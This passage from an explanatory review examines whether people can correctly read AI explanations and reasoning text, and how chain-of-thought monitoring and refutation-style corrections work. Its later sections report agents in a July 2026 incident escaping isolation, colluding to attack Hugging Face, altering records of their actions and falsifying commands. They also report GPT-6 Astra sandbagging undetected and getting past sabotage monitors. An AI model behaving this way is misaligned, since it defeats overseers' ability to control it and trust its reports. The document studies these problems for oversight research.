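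Results are less encouraging when models explain unusual behavior. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising responses by language models to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find out why they occurred. For example, one model misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

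Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on explanations from thousands of such investigations. Five reader models, ranging from weak to strong, then used the trained models' explanations to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. Before the training, the explanations helped none of the readers. After it, the explanations helped the weak readers but made the strong ones less accurate. The researchers think that the trained models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong, and that the strong readers were capable enough to be misled by them. They also warn that a weak reader may fail to use an explanation that is largely correct.

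They suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. A model's behaviour is more regular when it classifies patients from a table than when it makes an odd mistake in a long conversation. An overseer is more likely to need an explanation for the odd mistake, so the favourable results may not hold for the cases she finds hardest.

### Whether models can replace human readers

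The evidence on whether language models predict as people do is mixed. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human readers almost as well as the readers agreed with each other. On general-knowledge questions, agreement was 0.486 between GPT-4 and people and 0.504 between people, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In Hong and Roth's first study, by contrast, the language model that acted as reader made the same yes-or-no prediction as the human participants only 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. Two readers guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. These overall figures match the paper's breakdown for GPT-3.5, the weaker of the two models it used as readers. The breakdown for GPT-4.1, the stronger model, averages about 57% in both conditions, so its predictions were no closer to people's. The paper doesn't report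 how often two people agreed with each other, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement between the models and people is ordinary disagreement between readers.

The two studies may conflict because they gave people different tasks. Chen and colleagues' readers had to pass an exam, and then judged whether an explanation logically implied an answer. They could use common sense only for what the explanation didn't cover. Hong and Roth's volunteers just predicted what the robot would answer. Strict rules probably bring people's judgments closer to those of language models by removing many of the inferences people would otherwise add, but researchers studying misreadings need to see those inferences.

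Language models and people also gained very different amounts from explanations in Hong and Roth's study, partly because of the scoring. The models could decline to predict, which counted as wrong, while people had to guess. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 48% to 81% when it received GPT-4's reasoning text. About 29 of those 33 points came from attempting more questions. GPT-3.5 attempted 57% of the questions without the text and 91% with it, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%.

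An investigator can still use language models to try out hundreds of changed cases cheaply, discard those that are too easy or badly worded, and roughly check whether the explanations carry any useful information. But he has to ask credit officers to find out what they read into an explanation.

### Separating a bad explanation from a bad reading

A low prediction score doesn't show what went wrong, because unfaithful explanations and misread ones both lower it. The strong language models in Karvonen and colleagues' study may well have lost accuracy by correctly following explanations that were wrong.

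Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that the explanation, taken at its word, implies one of them. Let *f* be the share of cases where the implied answer is what the model really does, and *r* the share where the reader infers the implied answer. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the reader's accuracy is

$$f r + (1 - f)(1 - r)$$

If an explanation is right 90% of the time and readers interpret it correctly 70% of the time, their predictions of the model are 0.63 + 0.03 = 66% accurate. Accuracy is also 66% if the explanation is right 70% of the time and readers interpret it correctly 90% of the time. In the first case the bank should reword the explanation or train its officers, and in the second it should fix or remove the explanation.

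To tell these cases apart, the investigator needs to know what the explanation implies as well as what the model does:

1. As for a scope test, two people write separate answer keys. These record what the explanation, taken at its word, implies for each changed application: approve, refuse or cannot tell. Both people finish before seeing the model's decisions.
2. The investigator runs the model several times on each changed application and records its usual decision. He sets aside applications where it has no usual decision, and reports how many there were.
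3. He randomly assigns officers to see no explanation, the real explanation, or one that a different model gave for the same decision.
4. Each officer answers "approve", "refuse" or "cannot tell from this", then makes a forced guess, rates her confidence and gives a reason.
5. He compares the officers' answers with the implied answers, and the implied answers with the model's decisions.

For example, the explanation for an applicant with eight months in their job might be "The model refuses anyone with less than a year in their job". If the changed application asks for a smaller loan but keeps the eight months, the implied answer is "refuse". If it gives the applicant three years in the job, the implied answer is "cannot tell", because the model may have other grounds for refusing. An officer who answers "approve" in the second case has wrongly taken the rule to mean that the model approves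 anyone with longer employment. This is an out-of-scope inference even if the model does approve the application.

Where the explanation does imply a decision, there are four possible results:

| Officer's prediction and implied answer | Implied answer and model's decision | Diagnosis | Officer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The explanation worked | Right |
| Same | Different | She read a wrong explanation correctly | Wrong |
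| Different | Same | She did not follow a right explanation | Wrong |
| Different | Different | She did not follow a wrong explanation | Right |

An ordinary prediction test counts the last row as a success. The officer's written reason shows whether she misread the explanation or understood it and rightly didn't believe it. Her reason also helps with interpreting the third row, where she may have relied on her own knowledge of lending instead of the explanation.

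Repeated runs are necessary because language models can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable (2026)* warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about whether an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by considering a hypothetical reader who always predicts a model's most common answer. That reader would achieve 78% of the possible improvement for one model and 91% for another. Real readers achieved about 35% for both, so randomness accounted for some, but not most, of the shortfall.

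Comparing officers' predictions with those they make using a different model's explanation shows whether they learned anything about this model. If they predict equally well with either explanation, the text probably just reminded them how lending works. The investigator should also include a few deliberately wrong explanations to check that the test can detect them. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

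An explanation can also help readers predict the model well without being faithful. If the bank's model relies on postcode and its letters cite income, officers who believe the letters will usually predict its decisions correctly, because richer applicants tend to live in certain postcodes. The investigator can expose this by changing the postcode but not the income. Applications with these combinations of postcode and income may be rare in the bank's files, so he will have to make some up and check that a loan officer finds them believable.

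An officer can predict wrongly even when the explanation is true and her reasoning is sound, because the model may classify a fact differently than she does. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model whose explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores expects it to answer that pigs can use chopsticks. If the model doesn't classify pigs as omnivores, it will answer "no" and still be consistent with its explanation. At the bank, an officer may count six years with one employer as six years in the job, while the model counts only the four months since the applicant's promotion. She will then predict wrongly, even though she understood the explanation as any colleague would. Her written reason should reveal the mismatch, because she will mention the six years.

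## Testing how people read a model's reasoning text

Reasoning text appeals to overseers as evidence because it is part of the process that produced the output. In Hong and Roth's comparison of explanation types, it also improved a reader model's predictions more than any other type. But overseers usually read it to learn what led the model to its output, and they may understand the text and still not know.

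### Deleting one sentence at a time

In a 2025 experiment, researchers tested whether people can tell which parts of a reasoning text influenced later parts. They used 15 school maths problems and two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They defined influence by what happens when a sentence is missing:

1. Split the model's reasoning text into sentences and choose one as the target.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and leave the rest of the text before the target unchanged.
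3. Have the model write the target sentence again.
4. Compare the two versions. If the meaning has changed significantly, the target depends on the deleted sentence.

The researchers had the models always choose the most likely next word, so that chance could not cause a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the two versions from 1 to 10.

Eighty people, almost all university graduates, then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a problem, the reasoning text up to the target, and four earlier sentences as options. The target depended on only one of the four. Participants knew the definition and also saw how the target would have begun without the crucial sentence.

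Participants chose correctly 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. Scores did not differ significantly with scientific background, having a higher degree, frequency of AI use, time spent on a question or how well people expected to do. Only 12 participants were unfamiliar with reasoning text, so familiarity could still change scores by a few percentage points.

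People did better with DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8%) than with Qwen3's (20.9%). The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that participants weren't guessing and that something in those texts led them to choose the wrong sentences. But with only about 25 questions per model, a few unusual questions could explain part of the gap.

Agreement between readers wasn't a reliable sign that they were right. On half of the questions (25), at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct on ten of them, or 40%. (The study's abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.) Overseers who all read a text the same way may therefore all be wrong.

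### The influence of "Okay, let's see"

In one question from the experiment, a man wants 16 glasses. A glass costs 5 dollars, but every second one costs only 60% of that. DeepSeek-R1 worked out that a pair costs 8 dollars and eight pairs cost 64 dollars. The target was its next sentence: "Wait, is that right?"

| Option | Sentence in the reasoning text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see." | Correct |
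| B | States the two prices | Wrong |
| C | Observes that every other glass is cheaper | Wrong |
| D | Calculates that a discounted glass costs 3 dollars | Wrong, but the most popular choice |

Without "Okay, let's see", the model's next sentence began "Therefore, the total cost should be". Both versions of the text already contained the 64 dollars, so the model would probably have given the same answer. The discounted price would help an overseer see where the 64 dollars came from. Participants who chose the discounted price misjudged what made the model write one sentence, but they may have understood the calculation.

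Deletion tests can also fail when the text repeats a fact. In one question, the target sentence multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's number. Most people said this sentence depended on the earlier statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. That answer was wrong according to the key, but the statement appeared again immediately before the target. Deleting one copy left the other in place, so the deletion couldn't show whether the fact mattered.

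The researchers argue that a person must identify these dependencies for their understanding of the text to match the model's computation. That is reasonable if understanding means following the computation sentence by sentence, but most oversight requires less. Ana could learn from her database agent's reasoning text that it was about to delete customers who hadn't changed their details, without knowing which earlier phrase had affected the wording of that plan.

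Still, the filler phrase in the glasses question apparently made the model more likely to check its work, and such a check could change the result when the first answer is wrong. A reader who skips these phrases as padding is applying an assumption from human conversation to the model.

### Steps that change the answer

An overseer is more likely to care about the answer than about the next sentence. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by how much it changes the chance that the model will reach its original final answer. They call this the step's advantage:

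$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here *s* is the problem and the text before the step, and *a* is the step. *V(s)* is how often the model reaches that final answer when it continues from *s*, and *Q(s, a)* is how often it does so when it continues from *s* plus *a*. The researchers estimated both by having the model continue 50 times from each point.

In a model's long reasoning text about a geometry problem, one sentence mentioned a possible error in the problem setup, and a later one mentioned a possible error in the position of point A. The two sentences look equally important. The first didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a wrong sign.

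Such steps are rare. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered with its reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. With reasoning mode on, 61% of its responses were, from the first step onwards, more likely than not to end correctly. In those responses, text that looks like a search for the answer mostly follows a path the model was already likely to take.

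A hint in the prompt can have the same effect. Du and colleagues gave this model 100 stories whose authors were widely judged to be in the wrong, and asked for a verdict on each. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that mattered by their measure. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step. An overseer could read the other 85% as careful deliberation, although the verdict was practically settled before the model wrote its first sentence.

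The researchers then tested whether language models could find the important steps from the text alone. Without special training, the best model scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training helped, but mainly for wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important when the final answer was wrong, compared with 8% to 16% when it was right. This may be partly because the decisive step in wrong answers was often the one that gave the answer, which is easy to spot.

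These readers were language models, and people may see different things in the text. But the result makes it less likely that the human participants failed only because their test concerned the next sentence, since the important steps were still hard to see when the test measured the right outcome.

The advantage can also miss a step that the answer requires. Suppose a strong model evaluates a logical expression correctly no matter where in its text it resumes. Every step then has an advantage of zero, including one that works out a necessary part of the expression. To find out whether a fact was needed, an investigator should change the fact as well as measure how the model's chances of answering correctly changed when it wrote the fact down.

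The school maths problems may also have been a poor choice. Du and colleagues found that fewer responses contained important steps when problems were easy than when they were hard. A model that can solve a problem without writing much relies less on its reasoning text, so hard problems would be a fairer test of whether people can follow how it uses that text.

### Finding a mistake

People can do well when they only have to check the reasoning. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. Participants read solutions by GPT-5 in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning and one that stated a plan before carrying it out. Some solutions contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

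In plain step-by-step solutions, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions. With the plan-first format, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms in 19.2% of correct solutions. Yet slightly more people preferred the plan-first format overall (26% against 22%), so overseers' preferences are a poor guide for choosing a format.

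In a separate task, participants had an agreement score of 0.30, where 1 would be perfect, on which step in the plain format led most directly to the answer. Their score was 0.07 on which step introduced an important supporting fact. So people may be able to check whether a line is correct without agreeing on its purpose.

Each participant saw each format only once in the error task, so the percentages come from small numbers of readings. The solutions also averaged only about four steps, and GPT-5 wrote them to follow format instructions, so they were not raw reasoning text. Raw reasoning text in Du and colleagues' data ran to hundreds of steps, sometimes more than a thousand, and an overseer may miss a bad calculation in text that long even if they would find it in a four-step solution.

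### Notes that only their writer has to understand

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains how reasoning text can help a model reach the right answer and still mislead people. It asks the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would write whatever helped you continue, perhaps in abbreviations, and might do several calculations in your head before writing down one result. Someone else reading the board could easily misunderstand it.

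A language model works similarly. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If *S<sub>k</sub>* is the text so far and *M* is the model, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Nothing else carries over from one round to the next. Programmers call such stored information a program's state, and Levy and colleagues argue that reasoning tokens are best understood as state. They exist to make the next round possible, and need not describe what happened in the last one.

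Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. It starts with 1, and each later number combines all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

After writing 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, the program computes (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42. It needs the five earlier numbers, but they don't show the multiplication and addition that produced 42. A person who treats those numbers as an explanation assumes that the text contains all of the work, which the paper calls the mistake of completeness.

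Suppose a second program adds 10 to every number before writing it down and subtracts 10 when reading it back. Its notes are 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and it still reports 42. The 15 stands for 5, so anyone who reads it as fifteen is wrong, even though the program makes no error. This is the mistake of shared meaning, the assumption that the model uses symbols as the reader does. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise be a model's code for something else.

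The example shows that such a code is possible, but not that models use one. Models learn words from human writing, which is some reason to expect them to use those words in the usual way. Hong and Roth's results also suggest substantial shared meaning, since one language model's reasoning text helped a different model predict the first model's answers. However, the two models may share conventions that people don't.

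The whiteboard analogy can also support the opposite conclusion. If only tokens carry over between rounds, a model that pursues a plan through many rounds has to write some of it down, unless it can work the plan out again each time. The overseer's ability to find the plan then depends on whether the model writes it in ordinary language.

### The case for reading it anyway

Korbak and others argued in 2025 that because today's models reason in natural language, people can check that reasoning for an intent to misbehave. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues build on this argument in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), saying that on difficult tasks the model needs to write as part of its computation, so it has to reveal some of its reasoning. Du and colleagues cite work by Emmons and by Von Arx for the similar point that reasoning text tends to be faithful when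 the model needs it to perform well.

Monitoring a model's reasoning text is easier than tracing how each sentence depends on earlier ones. A monitor, whether a person or another AI system, only has to notice a sentence about, for example, tricking a user into handing over control of a computer, without working out which earlier sentence prompted it.

Emmons and colleagues propose two scores, each from 0 to 4, for how well a text supports such monitoring. *Legibility* measures whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. *Coverage* measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. A language model assigns the scores, only for difficult tasks that the tested model got right.

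Legibility is judged for an unaided reader with the language skills of the person who gave the task, so text in a different language from the prompt scores 0. Coverage is judged for a reader with the same expertise as that person, who must be able to reach the answer from the text without further substantial reasoning. A complete solution in German to a problem written in English therefore gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. If the problem is to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle and the whole text is "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5", it gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage.

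Five models scored close to the maximum:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two models in the sentence-deletion experiment, where readers identified the influential sentence in its texts only 37.8% of the time. The tasks were different, but the two results are compatible, because a text can be easy to follow and sufficient for a person to reach the answer even if the model got there another way. Emmons and colleagues accept this and distinguish their scores from faithfulness. Under their rules, a text in which the model derives the right answer, rejects it in favour of an imaginary "Newton's law of triangles" and then reports the right answer still gets full marks, because the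 necessary reasoning is there to read.

The assumed reader may also differ from the actual overseer. Emmons and colleagues suppose that the first person to monitor a model is the one who gave it the task, but an engineer might set an agent to work on a bank's database while a compliance officer reviews what it did. Text that is complete for the engineer can leave the officer to fill in several steps, and a language model's score of the text for the engineer would not reflect those gaps.

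### Ordinary words with private meanings

Visibly odd vocabulary is easier to catch than an ordinary word with a private meaning, because a sentence containing such a word can look completely normal. Emmons and colleagues tested their scoring method on text that they had encoded, filled with nonsense words, or rewritten in a non-standard style that Schoen and others had found in some models' reasoning. Legibility scores fell to between 0% and 50%, depending on how severe the change was. None of the changes gave an ordinary word a private meaning.

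An incident in July 2026 produced several examples. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) drew on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and raw reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

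The agents called the automatic scorer "causal" because they believed it would check how they got an answer, not just whether the answer was right. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its answer illegitimately, because they thought the scorer would disqualify it. A security engineer who read "poisoned" in one agent's text might reasonably think of data an attacker had tampered with. The agents' meaning came from common ground they had built in earlier exchanges.

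The investigators made a mistake of this kind themselves. They saw the term "PHASEONE" in the messages and reasoning text and took it for a phase of a project, which was a plausible reading. They learned that it was the name of an agent only during their third visit to OpenAI, more than two weeks after their first. In their report, they also marked parts of some reasoning passages that they were unsure how to interpret. So experts can misread a word even when they have access to the raw text.

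Even so, they could infer a good deal about why the agents acted. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. It also found that agents had joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. As far as METR could tell, the agents' belief about the scorer was false, but it helps explain why they worked so hard to alter the records of what they had done. Someone who saw only their actions would have had trouble working that out.

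These conclusions are about broad motives, and METR had a great deal of text to compare. The investigators could not read it all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the records they evaluated also contained small-scale falsification, in which an agent had replaced a command it ran with a different one. An overseer with one agent's text and an hour to review it would be in a much weaker position, and should at least compare the text with logs that the agent could not change.

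### What the newest models leave out

Reasoning text can become less informative while remaining readable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its reasoning text than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

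Gizmodo and The Stack both reported that the system card, a longer technical document about the model, describes this as a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which here means how much evidence of misbehaviour the reasoning text contains. The decline therefore has more to do with what the text omits than with how clear it is. An overseer might understand every sentence of Astra's text and have no sign that something is missing.

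OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument that a model has to write down its reasoning to do hard tasks. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the reasoning text, some of the drop could be misbehaviour that the text no longer revealed.

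A model's design may also reduce how much it needs to write. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing each token. In the whiteboard story, this is like doing more work in your head during each ten-second interval. The experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would take the design further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. They were not necessarily worried that the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

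A test of how overseers read reasoning text is valid only for the model that wrote the text. A bank that switches to a new model should test again, even if the new model's text looks the same.

### Writing the questions

An investigator can avoid the weakness of the sentence-deletion experiment by starting from what the overseer has to decide. For Ana, who approves the database agent's work, four kinds of question would be useful:

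| What Ana needs to know | Question after she reads the text | Source of the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent will do | Which of these five records will it delete? | Logs of a run on a copy of the database |
| What a word means | Does "stale" include a customer who hasn't changed her details for two years? | The records to which the agent applied the word |
| What decided the outcome | Would it have deleted the same records if the request hadn't mentioned storage costs? | Repeated runs with and without that part of the request |
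| Whether the reasoning is sound | Which step, if any, contains an error? | An error that the investigator planted and a colleague checked |

As in a scope test, every question should also offer the answer "cannot tell from this text". That may be the only correct answer when the logs show that the agent considered something its text leaves out. Such questions are the most likely to reveal that Ana assumes the text is complete.

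The third kind needs the most computing. If the agent deletes the records in about half of its runs, the difference between 50 runs with the storage costs and 50 without has a standard error of ten percentage points. That is small enough to detect a jump of 42 points like the one in the geometry problem, but not a change of ten points. With 200 runs of each type, the standard error falls to five points. The investigator should keep only the questions where the effect is clearly large or where he has enough runs to show that it is close to zero.

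The investigator can first look for promising steps using a method that takes less computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each part of a reasoning text affects the probability of later parts. The number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of parts. On five datasets and four models, these estimates matched the models' behaviour better than those from alternative methods. But a step that affects later text may not affect what the agent does, so the investigator still has to do the repeated runs before writing an answer key.

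The test should use the same kind of text that overseers see at work. Some companies show users a summary instead of the raw reasoning, and a summary can replace an agent's odd word with an ordinary one that means something else. The tasks should be hard enough that the agent needs its reasoning text, and the texts should be as long as usual. If Ana normally has five minutes to read 300 lines, she should have the same in the test.

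As in a prediction test, some overseers should answer after seeing only the request and the agent's final report, not the reasoning text. If they do better on the question about "stale" than overseers who read the reasoning, the reasoning text is probably making the word seem clearer than it is. The investigator can then use the readers' written reasons to find the sentence that misled them.

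## Correcting a misreading by stating the explanation's limits

When a test shows that overseers draw a conclusion their explanation can't support, giving them the missing information may not correct the misreading. For example, if credit officers read importance scores as advice about what to change, the bank could add a chart showing what changes would do. Xuan and colleagues tried this in the later stages of their interviews with nine credit card applicants, and it didn't reliably correct the misreadings.

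### Why more explanations didn't help

After showing participants the three explanations of Alex's credit score one at a time, the researchers put them all on one dashboard, which contained the answer to every question. Participants went through the questions again and said which explanation they had used for each answer.

Many participants settled on one explanation they found intuitive and used it for several questions. One worked out from the ICE curves which inputs had mattered most, saw that the importance scores seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. The scores do show which inputs mattered most, so the participant's answer was probably right for Alex. But the same method could fail for someone else, because a steep curve doesn't necessarily mean a high importance score.

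A second participant thought Alex's number of loans had helped him because it was at the peak of its curve and because the counterfactual didn't change it. The inference from the curve would be valid in an additive model, where an input at its peak adds at least as much as it does on average, so its importance can't be negative. But in a neural network like the one that scored Alex, the effect of one input can depend on the others, so an input at the peak of its curve can still have counted against him. A third participant couldn't make sense of the importance scores and ignored them.

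In the last stage, participants questioned a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. One asked about importance scores for Alex, received a chart of importance across all applicants, and found it "very confusing" that the order was different. Another read about importance scores and still believed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot gave them correct information but did not say that their earlier inference was unsupported, so they had no reason to give it up.

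The paper describes these cases but gives no count of how many participants changed their minds. The participants had also just defended their first answers aloud to an interviewer, which may have made them more reluctant to drop those answers.

### Naming the mistake and replacing it

Science teachers have a similar problem with pupils who learn the correct account but keep their old belief alongside it. One solution is a *refutation text*, which states the false belief, says it is wrong, and gives the correct account. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives this example: many people believe that the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered and threatened species, but this is not true, because the last subspecies came off the list in 1999.

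A common explanation of why this works assumes that people can't erase what they have learned, so a new account can only compete with the old belief, and it competes best when the reader has both in mind at once. Like the interview chatbot, an ordinary text gives the new account and leaves the reader to notice the conflict.

Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people and found that refutation texts improved learning by 0.41 standard deviations on average. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 76 studies, probably including many of the same ones. Compared with other texts, refutation texts raised accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations and lowered inaccurate ones by 0.38, although only ten studies measured inaccurate beliefs. An effect of 0.37 would put the average reader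 of a refutation text ahead of about 64% of those who read something else.

Effects vary widely around the average. Danielson and colleagues estimate that the effect on accurate beliefs in a new study could be anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26, so a particular text may do nothing or even make beliefs less accurate. The review cites evidence that naming a false belief rarely teaches it to people who never held it, and that any such backfire effect is small.

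The correction also has to be believable. *Belief in corrective feedback for common misconceptions* (Rich, van Loon and colleagues, 2017) compared telling people only whether they were right with also giving them a supporting explanation. According to Xuan and colleagues, people revised their misconceptions more successfully when they also received the explanation. A credit officer who reads "do not use these scores to advise applicants" without a reason may take it for legal caution and ignore it.

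### The Explanation Navigator

Xuan and colleagues rebuilt their chatbot on these lines and called it the Explanation Navigator. Suppose that a credit officer is looking at an applicant's importance scores and asks whether a higher income would have helped him. The program takes four steps:

1. A language model identifies what she wants to know, which is the effect of a change.
2. It compares this with a written description of what importance scores can and can't show.
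3. It tells her that the scores can't answer her question, because the software never tried a different income.
4. It shows her the ICE curve for income and explains why this chart does answer her question.

The interview chatbot had only the first and last steps. If the chart on the user's screen covers the question, the Navigator answers it. Otherwise, it states only the limit that matters for that question and shows a new chart beside the original. Ordinary software calculates the charts, so the language model can't invent the numbers, but it can choose the wrong chart. In a check of 100 questions, it chose a suitable tool for 83.

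To test the Navigator, the researchers recruited people online and kept 316 valid responses. Most participants reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. Each person worked with either importance scores or ICE curves, in one of three conditions. The baseline groups saw the chart with a brief note on what it shows. The limits-only groups also used a version of the chatbot that stopped after step 3, and the remaining groups used the full Navigator. Everyone practised on two sample applicants, then took the ten-question scope test without the chatbot. Six of the questions were outside the chart's scope.

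| Correct answers | Baseline | Limits only | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope, importance scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Outside the scope, ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Inside the scope, importance scores | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

With the answer options that the paper reproduces, random guessing would get about 28% of the outside-scope questions on importance scores right, so the baseline group did no better than chance, despite the note. Stating the limits improved accuracy considerably, and adding a suitable second chart improved it further. All of these differences on outside-scope questions were statistically significant. People who had used the full Navigator still missed more than a third of the questions they should have declined.

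### How much of the gain came from stating the limits

The limits-only groups may have done better than the baseline groups partly because they spent more time and received a strong hint. They took about 16 minutes over the study, compared with ten for the baseline groups. They also read an extra page with instructions to find out what the chart "can or cannot provide". The page listed suggested questions for the chatbot, some of them close to the test questions.

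They can't easily account for the further gain from the second chart. Both chatbot groups read that page, and their average times for the whole study differed by only half a minute. Outside the scope of ICE curves, people using the full Navigator still scored 26 points higher than those using the limits-only version. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the second chart gives people a contrast, so that someone who has seen which chart shows importance can more easily accept that an ICE curve doesn't.

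No group received the second chart without a statement of the limits. The researchers left this condition out because the interviews had shown it to be unreliable, but nine interviews can't show how it would have scored in this test. The experiment therefore supports adding a second chart to a statement of the limits, but it doesn't show how much the statement helps when people also have the chart.

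People may also have learned to answer "cannot tell" more often, whatever the question. Each participant asked the chatbot about 12 questions, more than three-quarters of them outside the chart's scope, so they may have read "this chart can't show that" up to nine times before the test. If they had only become more cautious, their scores on questions within the chart's scope should have fallen, but for importance scores they rose.

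For ICE curves, the evidence is less clear. The paper says that the full Navigator raised the inside-scope score by 13.4 points, but its text doesn't give the scores themselves. They should follow from the overall scores, because four of the ten questions were inside the scope:

$$\text{overall} = 0.4 \times \text{inside} + 0.6 \times \text{outside}$$

Working backwards gives inside-scope scores of about 76% for the baseline, 72% for limits only and 89% for the full Navigator. The fall from 76% to 72% is consistent with overuse of "cannot tell". But the paper also reports that the full Navigator was significantly better than the baseline on these questions and not significantly better than the limits-only version. That is hard to reconcile with these scores, because the full Navigator leads the limits-only version by about 17 points and the baseline by only about 13. One of the published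 figures may be wrong.

The paper's overall results for importance scores also don't match its separate scores. It reports 49.3% for the baseline group and 76.0% for the full Navigator, but the separate scores give 44.3% and 71.6%. The separate scores are safer to use.

The test also came straight after the chat. In *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts*, readers of refutation texts applied what they had learned to new texts they read soon afterwards, but not after a longer gap. An overseer needs to remember a limit for months. A bank that tries the Navigator should therefore test its officers again after a few weeks, and could include a group that sees the second chart with no comment.

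People's opinions of the explanations would have been a poor guide to these results. Ratings of how easy the charts were to understand didn't differ significantly between the conditions. People who learned only the limits of the importance scores rated that chart as less detailed than the baseline group did, although both groups saw the same chart, probably because they had become more aware of what was missing. A developer who relies on satisfaction surveys could therefore remove a warning that works.

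### Choosing the second explanation

The Navigator chooses a second explanation for each question, but a printed report or a fixed screen needs a pair chosen in advance. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose choosing a second explanation that covers the gap readers of the first are most likely to fill wrongly. The second explanation should add new information, possibly at a different level of detail, and repeat little of the first, while sharing enough with it for readers to connect the two.

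The proposal expresses the balance as

$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

where *H(Y)* is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation, *I(X;Y)* is the amount it shares with the first, and *IG(Y, X)* is what it adds. The gain is largest when the two share nothing, but then readers can't relate them, so a good pair gives up some of the gain. The paper suggests rough stand-ins for *H*, such as the number of inputs shown, but no way to measure the overlap. In practice, the formula is a reminder of what to look for.

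Two explanations make a good pair when each gives the reader a reason to doubt a mistake they might make from the other alone. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks. For one patient, its importance scores put cholesterol first, while its counterfactual lowers his risk by reducing his blood pressure and increasing his exercise. He might conclude from the scores alone that lowering his cholesterol would be enough, or from the counterfactual alone that cholesterol mattered less than blood pressure.

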